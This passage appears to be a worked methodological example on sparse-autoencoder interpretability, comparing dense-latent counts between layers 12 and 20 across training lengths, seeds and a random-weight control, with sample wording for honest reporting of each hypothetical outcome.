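| Tokens | Layer 12 | Layer 20, effect vanishes | Layer 20, effect remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 47 | 130 | 130 |
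| 100 million | 47 | 88 | 112 |
| 200 million | 46 | 58 | 97 |
| 400 million | 47 | 49 | 91 |
| 800 million | 47 | 48 | 90 |

At 50 million tokens there would have been no way to tell these outcomes apart from the dense count alone.

**If the effect vanishes.** A second seed gives 46 dense latents in layer 12 and 50 in layer 20. The researcher trains three more seeds for each layer to estimate the spread. The means are 47 and 48, with a standard deviation of 3 in each layer, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 5. There is no clear difference left for a random-weight control to explain. The paper could honestly print:

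> At a matched L0 of 80, we found no clear difference in the number of dense latents between layers 12 and 20 (means of 47 and 48 out of 16,384; 95% interval for the difference −3 to 5; five seeds per layer).

Suppose a smaller effect remains. A second seed gives 45 dense latents in layer 12 and 86 in layer 20. Over five seeds, the means are 47 and 90, with standard deviations of 3 and 5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 37 to 49. Layer 20 still has roughly twice as many dense latents when the researcher repeats the comparison at L0 values of 40 and 160, so the result doesn't depend on one sparsity setting.

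The random-weight control then tests whether the difference depends on what the language model learned. The researcher redraws the model's weights five times, trains new autoencoders to the same L0, and checks that their counts have settled. They average 33 dense latents in layer 12 and 35 in layer 20. The difference between the layers is therefore 43 in the trained model but only 2 in the random ones. With standard deviations of 3 and 4 in the random models, the 95% interval for the gap between those two differences runs from about 34 to 48. The paper could honestly print:

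> At a matched L0 of 80, layer 20 had a mean of 90 dense latents out of 16,384, and layer 12 had a mean of 47 (five seeds per layer; 95% interval for the difference 37 to 49). In models with random weights, the same layers differed by only 2 dense latents on average.

This sentence doesn't imply that layer 20 has more features, or that each extra latent has its own meaning. Some of the 43 extra latents could be antipodal pairs, so the researcher would have to test each one before saying what it represents.
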